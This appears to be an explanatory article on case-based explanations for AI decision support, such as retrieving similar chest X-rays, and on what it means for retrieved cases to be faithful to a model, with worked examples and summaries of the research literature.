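# Case-based explanations for AI-assisted decisions, and whether they must be faithful to the model

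## How past cases are used to support a decision

A case-based explanation is one or more past examples, usually with their labels, that a computer system shows to help a person judge a new example or a model's prediction about it. Physicians and car mechanics already reason from earlier cases without a computer. A case-based system searches for the right case and leaves the comparison, and often the decision, to the person.

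Suppose a doctor must decide whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. The hospital has a model trained on a few thousand earlier X-rays, each with a recorded diagnosis. The computer could show only the model's answer, "pneumonia", or it could also show one or two of the earlier X-rays with their diagnoses, so that the doctor can compare them with the new one. How much the comparison helps depends on which earlier X-rays the computer picks.

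### From an X-ray to its nearest neighbour

The model in this example is a classifier, a program that takes an input such as an image and returns one label from a fixed list, here "normal" or "pneumonia". It learns from a training set, which is a set of examples that already have labels. *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on this task with 3,166 chest X-rays, about half with each label, and 60% of them in the training set.

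Image classifiers of this kind are neural networks, which process an image through a series of layers, each computing new numbers from those of the layer before. The last layer before the final step produces the image's representation, a list of often several hundred numbers that the final step uses to pick a label. Because the final step must separate the classes, training tends to push X-rays with different diagnoses towards different regions of the space of possible representations.

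Liu and colleagues use Euclidean distance to measure how far apart two representations are. They subtract one list from the other number by number, square the differences, add them up and take the square root.

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$$

The nearest neighbour of a new X-ray is the stored X-ray at the smallest distance from it. In an invented example, two numbers represent each X-ray, and the model answers "pneumonia" whenever the first number is above 3. The new X-ray's representation is (4, 2), so the model answers "pneumonia". The computer stores five X-rays.

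| Stored X-ray | Representation | Distance from the new X-ray | Diagnosis on record | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 2) | 1 | normal | pneumonia |
| B | (4, 4) | 2 | pneumonia | pneumonia |
| C | (1, 2) | 3 | normal | normal |
| D | (0, 5) | 5 | normal | normal |
| E | (10, 10) | 10 | pneumonia | pneumonia |

The nearest neighbour is A. The calculation does not include how the X-rays look to a doctor. A network trained differently would turn the same six images into different numbers and might well put D closest.

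### Case-based reasoning

Case-based decision support is older than the neural networks it is now used with. Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, describes case-based reasoning as an alternative to the view that reasoning chains general rules together from scratch. The reasoner instead retrieves the most relevant earlier episode from memory and adapts it to the new situation. Programs that work this way cycle through retrieving a case, reusing its solution, revising it and retaining the result. Kolodner (1991), in *Improving Human Decision Making through Case-Based Decision Aiding*, proposed that the computer supply the cases and the person make the decision. She argued that people are good at using an analogous case but not always good at remembering the right one, which computers can do well.

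Kolodner's cases were the only help the user received. Researchers later also used cases to explain the output of models that do not themselves reason from cases. In *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999) used the trained model to measure the distance between cases, then retrieved the training cases closest to the one being explained. Their network predicted deaths from pneumonia. According to *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019), the method compared patients by the Euclidean distance between their values in the network's hidden layer, essentially the calculation above. Caruana and colleagues reported no trials with users, so they left open whether doctors would find the retrieved patients similar.

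### Three ways of selecting cases

With distances in hand, a system still needs a rule for choosing what goes on the screen. Liu and colleagues define three.

**Justification** shows the prediction together with the nearest neighbour from the predicted class. In symbols, if $x$ is the new example and $\hat{y}$ the label that the model predicts for it, the system searches only the training examples whose label is $\hat{y}$ and returns the one closest to $x$. For the new X-ray above, the doctor reads "pneumonia" and sees B, a diagnosed case of pneumonia. The case supports an answer that is already on the table. (Older writing uses the word more broadly: for Gates and Leake, in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, any account of why a system's answer is a good one counts as justification.)

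**Neutral decision support** shows the nearest neighbour from every class and withholds the model's prediction. The doctor sees A, labelled normal, and B, labelled pneumonia, and has to judge which one the new X-ray resembles more. Liu and colleagues expect most people to answer with that case's label. They describe the policy as a way to offer evidence without biasing the person towards the model's answer. They concede that when a new image lies close to the boundary between the classes, its nearest neighbours on both sides may look so much like it, and like each other, that the doctor can't use them to decide.

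**Persuasive decision support** shows the nearest example of the predicted class beside the farthest example of the other class, which here means B and D. This pair implies the prediction even if the screen doesn't show it, because one case should look much like the new X-ray and the other nothing like it. If the model had predicted "normal", the same rule would have picked A and E and pushed the doctor the other way. The policy therefore steers people towards the model's answer whether or not it is right. Liu and colleagues advise against using it in practice. They include it as a test of the model's distances, reasoning that it can steer people only if those distances match what people see.

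In their experiments, participants saw no predictions under any of these policies, so that they would focus on the similarity between images. This affects how to interpret the results, because a doctor who sees the word "pneumonia" may treat B quite differently from a participant who sees B alone.

### True labels and predicted labels

All of the selections above sorted the stored X-rays by their recorded diagnosis, as the definitions of Liu and colleagues require. But each X-ray also has the label the model would give it. The two labels differ for A, which is recorded as normal but which the model classifies as pneumonia.

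If the system sorted cases by the model's answers instead, justification would return A, the closest X-ray that the model labels as pneumonia. The doctor would then see a healthy chest offered as support for a diagnosis of pneumonia. If the recorded diagnosis were printed underneath, the doctor could see that the model had made a mistake on a very similar case, which is a reason to doubt it now. If only the model's answer were printed, the doctor would be misled about what pneumonia looks like. Sorting by the recorded diagnosis avoids this and returns B, a real case of pneumonia, but it skips the closer X-ray that the model got wrong.

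"True label" means the label on record, which can be wrong. In an example from Keane and Kenny, a network reads a handwritten "6" as a "0", and the image's nearest neighbours in the training set are images that look like a "6" but are labelled "0". A viewer who sees both the image and the label of each neighbour, and notices that they don't match, can tell where the mistake came from.

### Measuring whether the cases helped

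Suppose the doctor and the model each judge the same 100 X-rays separately. The doctor gets 70 right (the human-alone score) and the model gets 80 right (the model-alone score). The invented figures below show how their correct answers overlap.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 56 | 14 |
| **Doctor wrong** | 24 | 6 |

Now the doctor sees the model's answer and a case that supports it, and may change her mind. Assume she does so only where the two disagree, so the outcome depends on those 38 X-rays. If she switches to the model's answer on 20 of the 24 where it is right, and keeps her own on 10 of the 14 where it is wrong, the pair scores 56 + 20 + 10 = 86, which is better than either scores alone. Researchers call this complementary performance.

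A more convincing display could lower the pair's score. Suppose it leads her to switch on 22 of the 24 but hold out on only 1 of the 14. The pair now scores 56 + 22 + 1 = 79, still well above her own 70 but just below what the model would score alone. The loss comes from over-reliance, which means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. She did this 4 times with the first display and 13 times with the second. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call the opposite error, rejecting correct advice, under-reliance. In this example, it fell from 4 cases to 2.

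Both displays look successful if the doctor's score is compared only with their unaided score, which was the usual comparison for years. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reexamined earlier studies in which explanations had raised people's accuracy, and compared the teams with the model as well. In one study, people sorting genuine from deceptive reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help, while the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. If only accuracy mattered, it would have been better to use the model alone.

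Complementary performance also requires the doctor to be right on some cases that the model gets wrong. In the example, she can improve on the model's 80 correct answers only through the 14 X-rays that she alone gets right. If her correct answers all fell among the model's 80, choosing between the two answers could never take the pair above 80. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) illustrates this with two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time. It puts the correlation between their errors at about 0.8 if they trained at the same institution and share the same rules of thumb, and calculates that going with the more confident of the two would then probably not improve accuracy. At a correlation of 0.4, a gain becomes possible.

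Over-reliance is harder to measure than accuracy. On the 6 X-rays that both the doctor and the model get wrong, her final answer matches the model's, but she had chosen it before she saw any advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that one cannot infer reliance from such agreement. Neutral decision support makes over-reliance harder still to measure, because it gives no answer to accept. An experimenter can still split the items by whether the model was right and compare people's accuracy in each group with and without help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did this for 122 items, 46 that the model got right and 76 that it got wrong. One form of help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The paper interprets this gap as over-reliance. The gap alone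 does not establish this, because accuracy did not fall on the items the model got wrong. The paper also found that people who saw the model's outputs adopted its incorrect answers more often than not, which is stronger evidence of over-reliance.

### Resemblance to a model and resemblance to a person

All three selection policies assume that an X-ray close to the new one in the model's numbers will also look similar to the doctor. The toy example obscured this assumption. Nugent and Cunningham (2005) chose explanatory cases by first estimating which features mattered to the model near the case being explained. They expected cases that better reflected the model's solution to be "more convincing explanations".

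Images that a network treats as similar often don't look similar to people. Liu and colleagues show a network that separates butterflies from moths with high accuracy, yet the nearest neighbour it returns for a test image looks rather unlike it. The same could happen with X-rays. *CNNs trained with adult data are useful in pediatrics* describes a pneumonia classifier trained on images cropped to the thorax, out of concern that the network might otherwise focus on areas outside it. A network that does so could match two X-rays because of something at the edge of the film, while a doctor comparing the lungs sees no likeness.

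The past cases that a model treats as most similar to a new one may look unlike it to the doctor who has to decide. The system could show those cases anyway, since they are the closest by the model's own measure. Or it could choose cases using a second model, trained only to imitate human judgments of similarity. Those cases would look right to the doctor, but they would come from a different computation than the one that produced the prediction, and Liu and colleagues call the result persuasion rather than justification. They propose training a single representation both to make the prediction and to choose the cases, though they doubt that it can match the best classifier and human judgment perfectly at the same time.

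## What it means for a case to be faithful to a model

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Researchers would call cases unfaithful to the model that made the prediction if a separate model of human similarity judgments chose them.

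An explanation can be convincing without being faithful to the model, or the reverse. Suppose a developer attaches a text generator to a classifier and trains the generator on human-written explanations. The generator learns to produce what a person would have written about the input, so its explanations read well, but nothing ensures that they describe what the classifier did. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing explanation beside it, and assumes the explanation describes how the model reached the prediction.

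They also argue that human opinion can't measure faithfulness, because anyone able to tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. To show that better decisions don't establish faithfulness either, they imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the others and make better decisions, although no highlight reflects anything the model computed. The same could happen with X-rays if the retrieved cases tended to look more alike when the model was right.

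Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic will always find an input on which the two differ. They think it is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input.

Their definition is hard to apply to cases, because a case such as an old X-ray is a labeled picture with no statement about the model. What a reader can learn about the model from the X-ray depends on why the system chose it.

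### Four senses of faithfulness for a case

A case can be faithful in the sense of *determination*, meaning that the model used it when computing the prediction. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier finds the stored examples closest to the new one and returns the label that most of them have. No past X-ray can be faithful in this sense to an ordinary neural network, because whatever the network learned is in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Once training is over, the hospital could delete every old X-ray and the network would still give the same answers.

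The old X-rays did shape those parameters, though. A case is faithful in the sense of *influence* if including it in training changed what the model now predicts for the new example. The direct test is to remove the case, train the model again and compare the two predictions. Doing this for thousands of cases takes far too long, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to neural networks in 2017. Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, give the calculation, which comes to

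$$\text{influence of case } i \text{ on } x = -\,\nabla L(x)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x_i)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is on an example and which training tries to minimize. The gradient $\nabla L(x_i)$ lists how the loss on case $i$ changes as each parameter changes. The matrix $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters. Multiplying the gradient for case $i$ by $-H^{-1}$ estimates how far the parameters would move if training gave that case slightly more weight. Multiplying the result by the gradient for the new example $x$ estimates the resulting change in the loss on $x$. A negative number means more weight on the case would have made the model's output on $x$ less wrong.

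A case is faithful in the sense of *nearness* if its representation in the model is close to that of the new example. The selection policies of Liu and colleagues rely on this sense. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) propose a minimal check of whether a measure of nearness is related to the model at all. They rank all the training examples by closeness to a test example, once with the trained network and once with a copy whose parameters are random. If the two rankings largely agree, the measure does not reflect what the network learned. Euclidean distance in the last hidden layer passed. Distance between the raw inputs failed, as one would expect, but so did distance across all the hidden layers joined together. Passing shows that the ranking depends on the trained model, but not that near cases explain its answers.

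A case can also be faithful if it has *predictive value*, meaning that seeing it helps an observer predict what the model will do with other inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to language models' explanations of their own answers. Unlike the other senses of faithfulness, this one depends on the observer as well as the model.

### How the senses come apart

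A classifier with two coordinates is enough to separate all four. It answers "positive" when the first coordinate exceeds 0 and "negative" otherwise, and it ignores the second coordinate. The new example is (0.2, 0), so the answer is "positive". Case A is (0.3, 5) and case B is (−0.1, 0.1). Their distances from the new example are

$$d_A=\sqrt{0.1^2+5^2}\approx 5.0 \qquad d_B=\sqrt{0.3^2+0.1^2}\approx 0.32$$

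B is about sixteen times nearer than A, yet the classifier gives B the opposite answer. Distance counts both coordinates, and A is far away only because of the one the classifier ignores. Showing B as the nearest neighbour would report the distances accurately but would not show what decided the prediction.

A case's influence depends on how the model is trained, so the example needs a training procedure. Suppose the training set also contains C at (0.1, 8) and D at (−0.9, 3), and that training puts the threshold halfway between the lowest first coordinate among the positive cases and the highest among the negative ones. These are 0.1 for C and −0.1 for B, so the threshold is 0. The last column below shows, for each case, where the threshold would fall if the model were trained without it.

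| Case | Coordinates | Classifier's answer | Distance from (0.2, 0) | Threshold without the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (−0.1, 0.1) | negative | 0.32 | −0.4 |
| D | (−0.9, 3) | negative | 3.2 | 0 |
| A | (0.3, 5) | positive | 5.0 | 0 |
| C | (0.1, 8) | positive | 8.0 | 0.1 |

None of the four cases determined the answer, because the classifier compared 0.2 with 0 and did not use any stored example. A had no influence, since the threshold stays at 0 without it. C supported the answer, because removing C would raise the threshold to 0.1 and leave the new example only half as far above it. But C is the farthest case from the new example. The policy that Liu and colleagues call justification would search only the positive cases and return A, which is neither the nearest case nor an influential one.

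Predictive value gives yet another ordering, in which B, the case with the opposite label, is the better one to show. Suppose an observer knows that the new example is positive and has to guess the classifier's answer for (−0.2, 5). If she has seen only A, she will probably guess "positive", because the point is close to A, and she will be wrong. If she has seen B instead, she knows that a small drop in the first coordinate, with hardly any change in the second, was enough to flip the answer, so she has a better chance of guessing "negative".

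Real networks are less prone to this, because training pushes examples of different classes apart. Hanawa and colleagues measured how often the top-ranked training example had the label that the model predicted. The nearest neighbour in the last hidden layer did 88% of the time on average, compared with 37% for the example that influence functions ranked highest. They treat a matching label as a minimum condition for plausibility, arguing that users will ignore a model that calls an image a cat because a similar image was a dog. That is a reasonable test of plausibility, but it would be a mistake to use it as a test of faithfulness, since B in the example above really is the nearest case.

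Pezeshkpour and colleagues ranked training examples by nearness and by influence on two language tasks and found only a modest correlation between the two rankings. They then removed the top-ranked examples, retrained the model and measured how far the probability of its original answer fell. On the first task, judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, removing the 50 nearest examples lowered the probability by 0.028, the same as removing 50 at random. Removing 500 examples lowered it by 0.540 for the nearest, 0.526 for those with the highest estimated influence and 0.021 for random ones. On the second task, identifying the logical relation between two sentences, removing the 500 nearest lowered the probability by 0.266 and removing the 500 most influential lowered it by 0.407. Large groups of near examples therefore affected the answer, but a case-based explanation shows only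 one or two examples, and the film-review result for 50 gives little reason to assume that so few were influential because they were near.

Influence can also be a poor way to choose which examples to show. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) found that the most influential training examples were on average less relevant to the new example than a random selection. The paper's results don't establish whether the influence estimates were inaccurate or influential examples just tend to be irrelevant. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that training examples on which the model still had a high loss dominated the basic influence rankings, whichever test example they looked at, and this may contribute to the problem. Such a list might help someone find faulty labels, but a doctor wouldn't learn much from seeing the same few odd X-rays beside every patient.

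### Letting the cases make the prediction

One way to guarantee that the cases determine the prediction is to change the model. *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) replaces the last step of a neural network with a simple model that bases each decision on a known set of training examples.

1. Train a neural network on the task in the usual way.
2. Run all the training examples through it once more and store the representation of each.
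3. Fit a transparent model, such as nearest neighbours, to the stored representations and their labels.
4. For a new input, let the network compute the representation and let the transparent model choose the label. Show the user the training examples that the transparent model used.

With nearest neighbours, the examples shown to the user are the ones whose labels determined the prediction. Su and colleagues also tried a decision tree and a clustering method. The tree sorts examples into groups by a series of threshold questions and returns the majority label of the input's group. The clustering method divides the training set into two or three clusters and returns the label of the cluster whose centre is closest to the input. They tested these methods on representations from three language models, using 9,900 statements that people had rated for toxicity and about 569,000 pairs of sentences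 in which the first may imply the second, contradict it or do neither.

| Transparent model | Change in accuracy, toxic statements | Change in accuracy, sentence pairs | Median removals to flip an answer (toxic statements; sentence pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.00 to +0.96 | −0.77 to +0.11 | 211; 77.5 |
| Decision tree | −0.22 to +0.32 | −0.92 to +0.18 | 24; 89 |
| Clustering | −0.96 to −0.21 | −2.82 to −0.12 | 6,377; 140,523 |

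The changes are in percentage points, relative to networks with accuracies of about 81% to 83% on the toxicity data and 90% to 92% on sentence pairs. The loss in accuracy is small or zero. But accuracy can stay high even when a model misses many toxic statements, because the toxicity data contain three harmless statements for every toxic one. With one of the language models, the decision tree lost only 0.22 points of accuracy, while the share of toxic statements it caught fell from 74% to about 62%.

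The larger problem is the number of cases. When a prediction rests on a vote among many examples, an explanation is fully faithful only if it shows all of them, and a user faced with dozens of texts may not read any. Su and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy, faithfulness and simplicity. The system can use many cases and show them all, which overloads the user. It can use many and show only a few, which hides part of the basis for the answer. Or it can use only a few and show those, which keeps the explanation faithful and short but may make the prediction worse.

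Showing only a few of many cases also requires choosing which ones to show. Suppose five neighbours vote three to two for "toxic", but the two nearest both voted "harmless". Showing only those two would contradict the answer. Su and colleagues suggest showing the nearest neighbours whose majority label matches the prediction. This removes the contradiction, but it also hides how close the vote was, which a user would want to know when deciding whether to trust the answer.

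The last column of the table limits what determination can mean. Su and colleagues looked for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would change an answer. With nearest neighbours on the toxicity task, the median was 211. If one voter disappears, the next nearest example takes its place and usually carries the same label. So the cases on the screen did produce the answer, but in most instances the answer would have been the same without them. These figures also leave out any effect that the removed examples had on the representation, because Su and colleagues kept the neural network fixed. (The decision tree's low figures come from the few inputs for which the search succeeded at all, 12% of toxic statements and 3% of sentence pairs.)

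A wrapper's cases are faithful only to the wrapper. In the two-coordinate example, a three-neighbour wrapper would use B, D and A and predict "negative" by two votes to one, while the original classifier predicts "positive". Su and colleagues state that the wrapper is not meant to approximate the original network. The disagreement is harmless if the hospital acts on the wrapper's prediction, since the wrapper is then the model in use. If the hospital kept the original network for its diagnoses and ran a wrapper beside it to supply the cases, determination would be lost. *Wrapper Boxes* shows what is given up for this kind of faithfulness, but Su and colleagues did not test whether people benefit from the cases.

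### Unfaithful cases from prototype models

Jacovi and Goldberg warn that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that still has to be verified. Prototype-based language models, for example, are designed to reason from cases, but Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*, found that the cases shown were often not the ones the models used to make their predictions.

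During training, such a model learns a small number of prototypes, each a point in the space of representations. Given a new text, it computes the similarity $M_j$ between the text and each prototype $j$. In most designs, a final layer then scores each class $c$ by multiplying each similarity by a weight $W_{cj}$, which expresses how strongly prototype $j$ counts towards $c$, and adding up the products.

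$$\text{score}_c=\sum_j W_{cj}M_j$$

The system predicts the class with the highest score. It explains the prediction by showing a training text for each of the most important prototypes.

An explanation can become unfaithful when the system selects the most important prototypes. The designs that Koulogeorge and colleagues examined ranked prototypes by similarity alone and ignored their weights. For example, if a text has a similarity of 0.9 to the first prototype and 0.5 to the second, and their weights for the predicted class are 1 and 3, the first contributes 0.9 to the score and the second contributes 1.5. The system would still show the first. Negative weights also allow a model to choose a class mainly because the text is unlike the prototypes of other classes, in which case none of the prototypes shown can represent the reason for the choice.

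A case can also be unfaithful when the system turns a prototype into something readable. A prototype is a list of numbers, so the system shows the training text whose representation is closest to it. The model did not use that text in its computation. Koulogeorge and colleagues measured the distance between each prototype and the text shown for it in two of these designs, and found a gap for every prototype.

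Their repair, Faithful Alignment, deals with each fault separately. The system ranks prototypes by the product of weight and similarity, and training keeps all the weights positive. After training, the developer moves each prototype onto the representation of its nearest training text, so that the model computes with the same text the user sees. Part of the repair therefore changes the model to fit the explanation, which can affect its accuracy. Average accuracy rose by 0.72 and 0.64 points in two of the three designs and fell by 2.94 points in the third, ProtoTex. Koulogeorge and colleagues describe the losses as minor, but some were large on individual tasks. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the accuracy of one version of ProtoTex dropped from 77.6% to 63.1%.

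Both the repaired prototype models and the wrappers still depend on a neural network to compute the representation. A user can inspect the last step and verify which cases entered it, but this doesn't make it any clearer why the network put those cases close to the new text.

### Why the word needs a stated sense and purpose

Researchers have no standard measure of faithfulness that could settle which sense is right. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validating faithfulness an open problem. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so each test relies on a proxy with its own assumptions.

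*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three established criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. The explanations point to features of the input, such as words or entries on a loan application. In the proof, a model gives an input with four features a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign different importance values to the features, so each ranks a different pair as the two most important.

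| Importance values for the four features | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Infidelity compares the importance values with the actual drops in score, here removing one feature at a time, so the explanation that lists those exact drops scores a perfect 0. Sufficiency is the drop in score when the model is given only the top two features, and comprehensiveness is the drop when it is given everything except those two. Features 1 and 2 matter most when removed singly, but they are nearly useless as a pair, because the score falls from 20 to 1 when the model is given only those two. Each explanation is best on one criterion and beaten on the other two,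 although every calculation is correct.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that everyone requires explanations to be faithful, meaning accurate about the model, but that this requirement is incompletely specified. For example, a highlighted set of words might mean that the prediction depends on those words or that those words alone would be enough to produce it. The explanation's accuracy can't be judged until someone chooses between these meanings. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the explanation's purpose.

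Their example is the notice that an American lender must send when it refuses credit, listing the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a method that would split the joint effect, giving 2 to each cause, so a notice with room for two reasons would list the missed payments and the inquiries. This is a defensible account of how much each factor contributed, but correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it. These notices are meant both to discourage discrimination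 and to help applicants find errors and improve their standing, and a ranking that serves one purpose may not serve the other.

The argument carries over to cases, although Shanklin and colleagues don't discuss them. A developer who suspects that mislabelled X-rays have corrupted a pneumonia model needs cases that are faithful in the sense of influence, because correcting those would change the model's answers. A patient disputing a diagnosis has a stronger claim to see the cases that determined it, if that kind of model has such cases. A hospital deciding where to trust the model needs cases with predictive value. It is less clear that any of these senses matters more to a doctor with one patient than whether the X-rays help her reach the right diagnosis. If a developer advertises "faithful cases" without saying which sense is meant, none of these people can tell whether the cases will meet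 their needs.

People can misunderstand "faithful" even when its sense is specified, because they supply a meaning of their own. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call the usual requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" for this reason. They examine systems in which one component selects words from a text and another makes the prediction from those words alone. The selected words are a faithful explanation by construction, since the predictor receives nothing else. But the selecting component can encode its own decision in the pattern of the selection, for instance by choosing words near the start for one class and near the end for another. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess such a system's decisions from only the positions of the selected words. It did better than chance, with up to 69% accuracy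 on film reviews, where guessing would give 50%. The design allows the predictor to use these positions too, though the result doesn't prove that it did.

A nearest-neighbour wrapper might match a new chest X-ray to an old one by something at the edges of the films. The old X-ray did then determine the answer, but a doctor who assumes the system compared the lungs will draw the wrong conclusion from it.

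## Why people and models disagree about which cases are similar

A classifier trained only on labels is rewarded only for predicting them correctly, so it can use any pattern that separates the classes, including one that no person would notice. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, using a portable machine that leaves a slightly different grain in the image. Grain then helps to predict pneumonia, so a network can reduce its errors by encoding it, and two X-rays with the same grain may have similar representations even if the lungs look very different.

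Training on labels also does nothing to make a model order the examples within a class as a person would. The two-coordinate classifier described earlier ignores the second coordinate, so rescaling that coordinate can change which cases are nearest without changing any prediction. The new example was (0.2, 0), and one of the positive cases, A, was (0.3, 5). If we add another positive case, F, at (2.2, 0), it is nearer to the new example than A is, at a distance of 2 compared with about 5. Dividing every second coordinate by 100 moves A to (0.3, 0.05) and leaves F where it was, so A becomes the nearer case, at a distance of about 0.11.

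$$d_A=\sqrt{0.1^2+0.05^2}\approx 0.11 \qquad d_F=\sqrt{2^2+0^2}=2$$

A is now the nearest neighbour, so a user who wanted a supporting case would see A instead of F. The classifier's answers are unchanged for every example, so the labels cannot be used to choose between the two versions. Real networks are more constrained than this because they usually turn nearly identical images into nearly identical numbers, so they can match some human judgments of similarity without being trained on them.

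### How researchers measure human similarity

To compare a model's distances with human judgments, researchers can ask people to rate how similar pairs of items are, such as two colours. Multidimensional scaling then arranges the items as points in space so that similar items lie close together. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes the result for musical tones. People judge two tones less alike the further apart they are in pitch, except that tones an octave apart seem more alike again, so the points form a helix.

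Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cat, Rat, Meow* that people use rating scales differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 5. A triplet question avoids this problem by asking only for a comparison. The participant sees a reference example and two candidates, and picks the candidate more like the reference.

An odd-one-out question shows three items and asks which is least like the other two. Each answer yields two similarity triplets. If someone picks c out of a, b and c, then b is closer to a than c is, and a is closer to b than c is. The best-known collection, THINGS, has 4.7 million such answers about 1,854 objects, according to *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026). These answers cover less than 0.5% of the possible questions, because 1,854 objects form more than a billion sets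 of three.

Triplet accuracy is the share of triplets where the model agrees with the person. For triplet $n$, let $r_n$ be the reference, $x_n^{+}$ the candidate the person chose, and $x_n^{-}$ the other candidate.

$$\text{triplet accuracy}=\frac{\text{number of triplets with } d(r_n,x_n^{+})<d(r_n,x_n^{-})}{\text{number of triplets}}$$

Guessing gives 50% on questions with two possible answers, but only 33% on odd-one-out questions, where the model pairs the two most similar of three items and chooses the one left over. Some researchers call both scores triplet accuracy. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), for example, uses the term for odd-one-out answers. A triplet accuracy of 55% can therefore be barely better than chance or well above it, depending on the type of question.

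A model can have fairly high triplet accuracy and still retrieve the wrong case, because triplet accuracy averages over the whole ranking and a case-based explanation shows only the top of it. Suppose a doctor ranks the five stored X-rays from the first example by how much they look like the new one and gets D, A, B, C, E. The model's distances give A, B, C, D, E. The five X-rays form ten pairs, each of which makes one triplet with the new X-ray as the reference. The doctor and the model disagree only on the three that compare D with A, B or C, so triplet accuracy is 70%. But the model would show A when the doctor would have chosen D.

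People also disagree with one another, which limits how well any model can do. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* measured this on odd-one-out questions that 30 people had each answered. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) compared each person's answer with the majority answer of the other 29, and the two matched 67.8% of the time. The paper also converts a model's similarities into probabilities, so that a model can express doubt about a close call. If $S_{bc}$ is the similarity between b and c, the probability that a is the odd one out is

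$$p(a)=\frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T}+e^{S_{ac}/T}+e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

where $T$ controls how much a difference in similarity counts. With similarities of 0.8 for b and c, 0.6 for a and b, and 0.5 for a and c, and with $T$ at 0.2, the model gives a 63% chance of being the odd one out, c 23% and b 14%.

### Objections to treating similarity as a distance

The comparison makes sense only if human similarity behaves enough like a distance. The philosopher Nelson Goodman doubted that there was any single relation to measure. In a 1972 essay, translated into French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (Goodman, 2020), he considers the idea that two things are more alike if they share more properties. If membership of any set counts as a property, every pair of things shares the same number of properties. With only three X-rays, a, b and c, the pair a and b belongs to two of the same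 sets, {a, b} and {a, b, c}, and every other pair also has two sets in common. With $n$ objects, each pair has $2^{n-2}$ sets in common.

Counting only the important properties would avoid this result, but Goodman replies that importance changes with the context and with people's interests. At an airport, a bystander may notice the shape, size and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passenger about where they are going. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and when. Similarity can still be measured, but the person asking has to state, or at least imply, what the comparison is for.

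*Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) argues against treating similarity as a mathematical distance. A distance must be the same in both directions, yet Tversky reported that people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. Distances must also obey the triangle inequality, which means that a route through a third point is never shorter than the direct one. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close on the map, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are hardly similar. Tversky acknowledged that such examples don't strictly refute the triangle inequality, but he thought they made it a poor foundation for a theory of similarity.

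He proposed comparing sets of features instead. If $A$ and $B$ are the features of a and b, his contrast model gives

$$S(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A-B)-\beta f(B-A)$$

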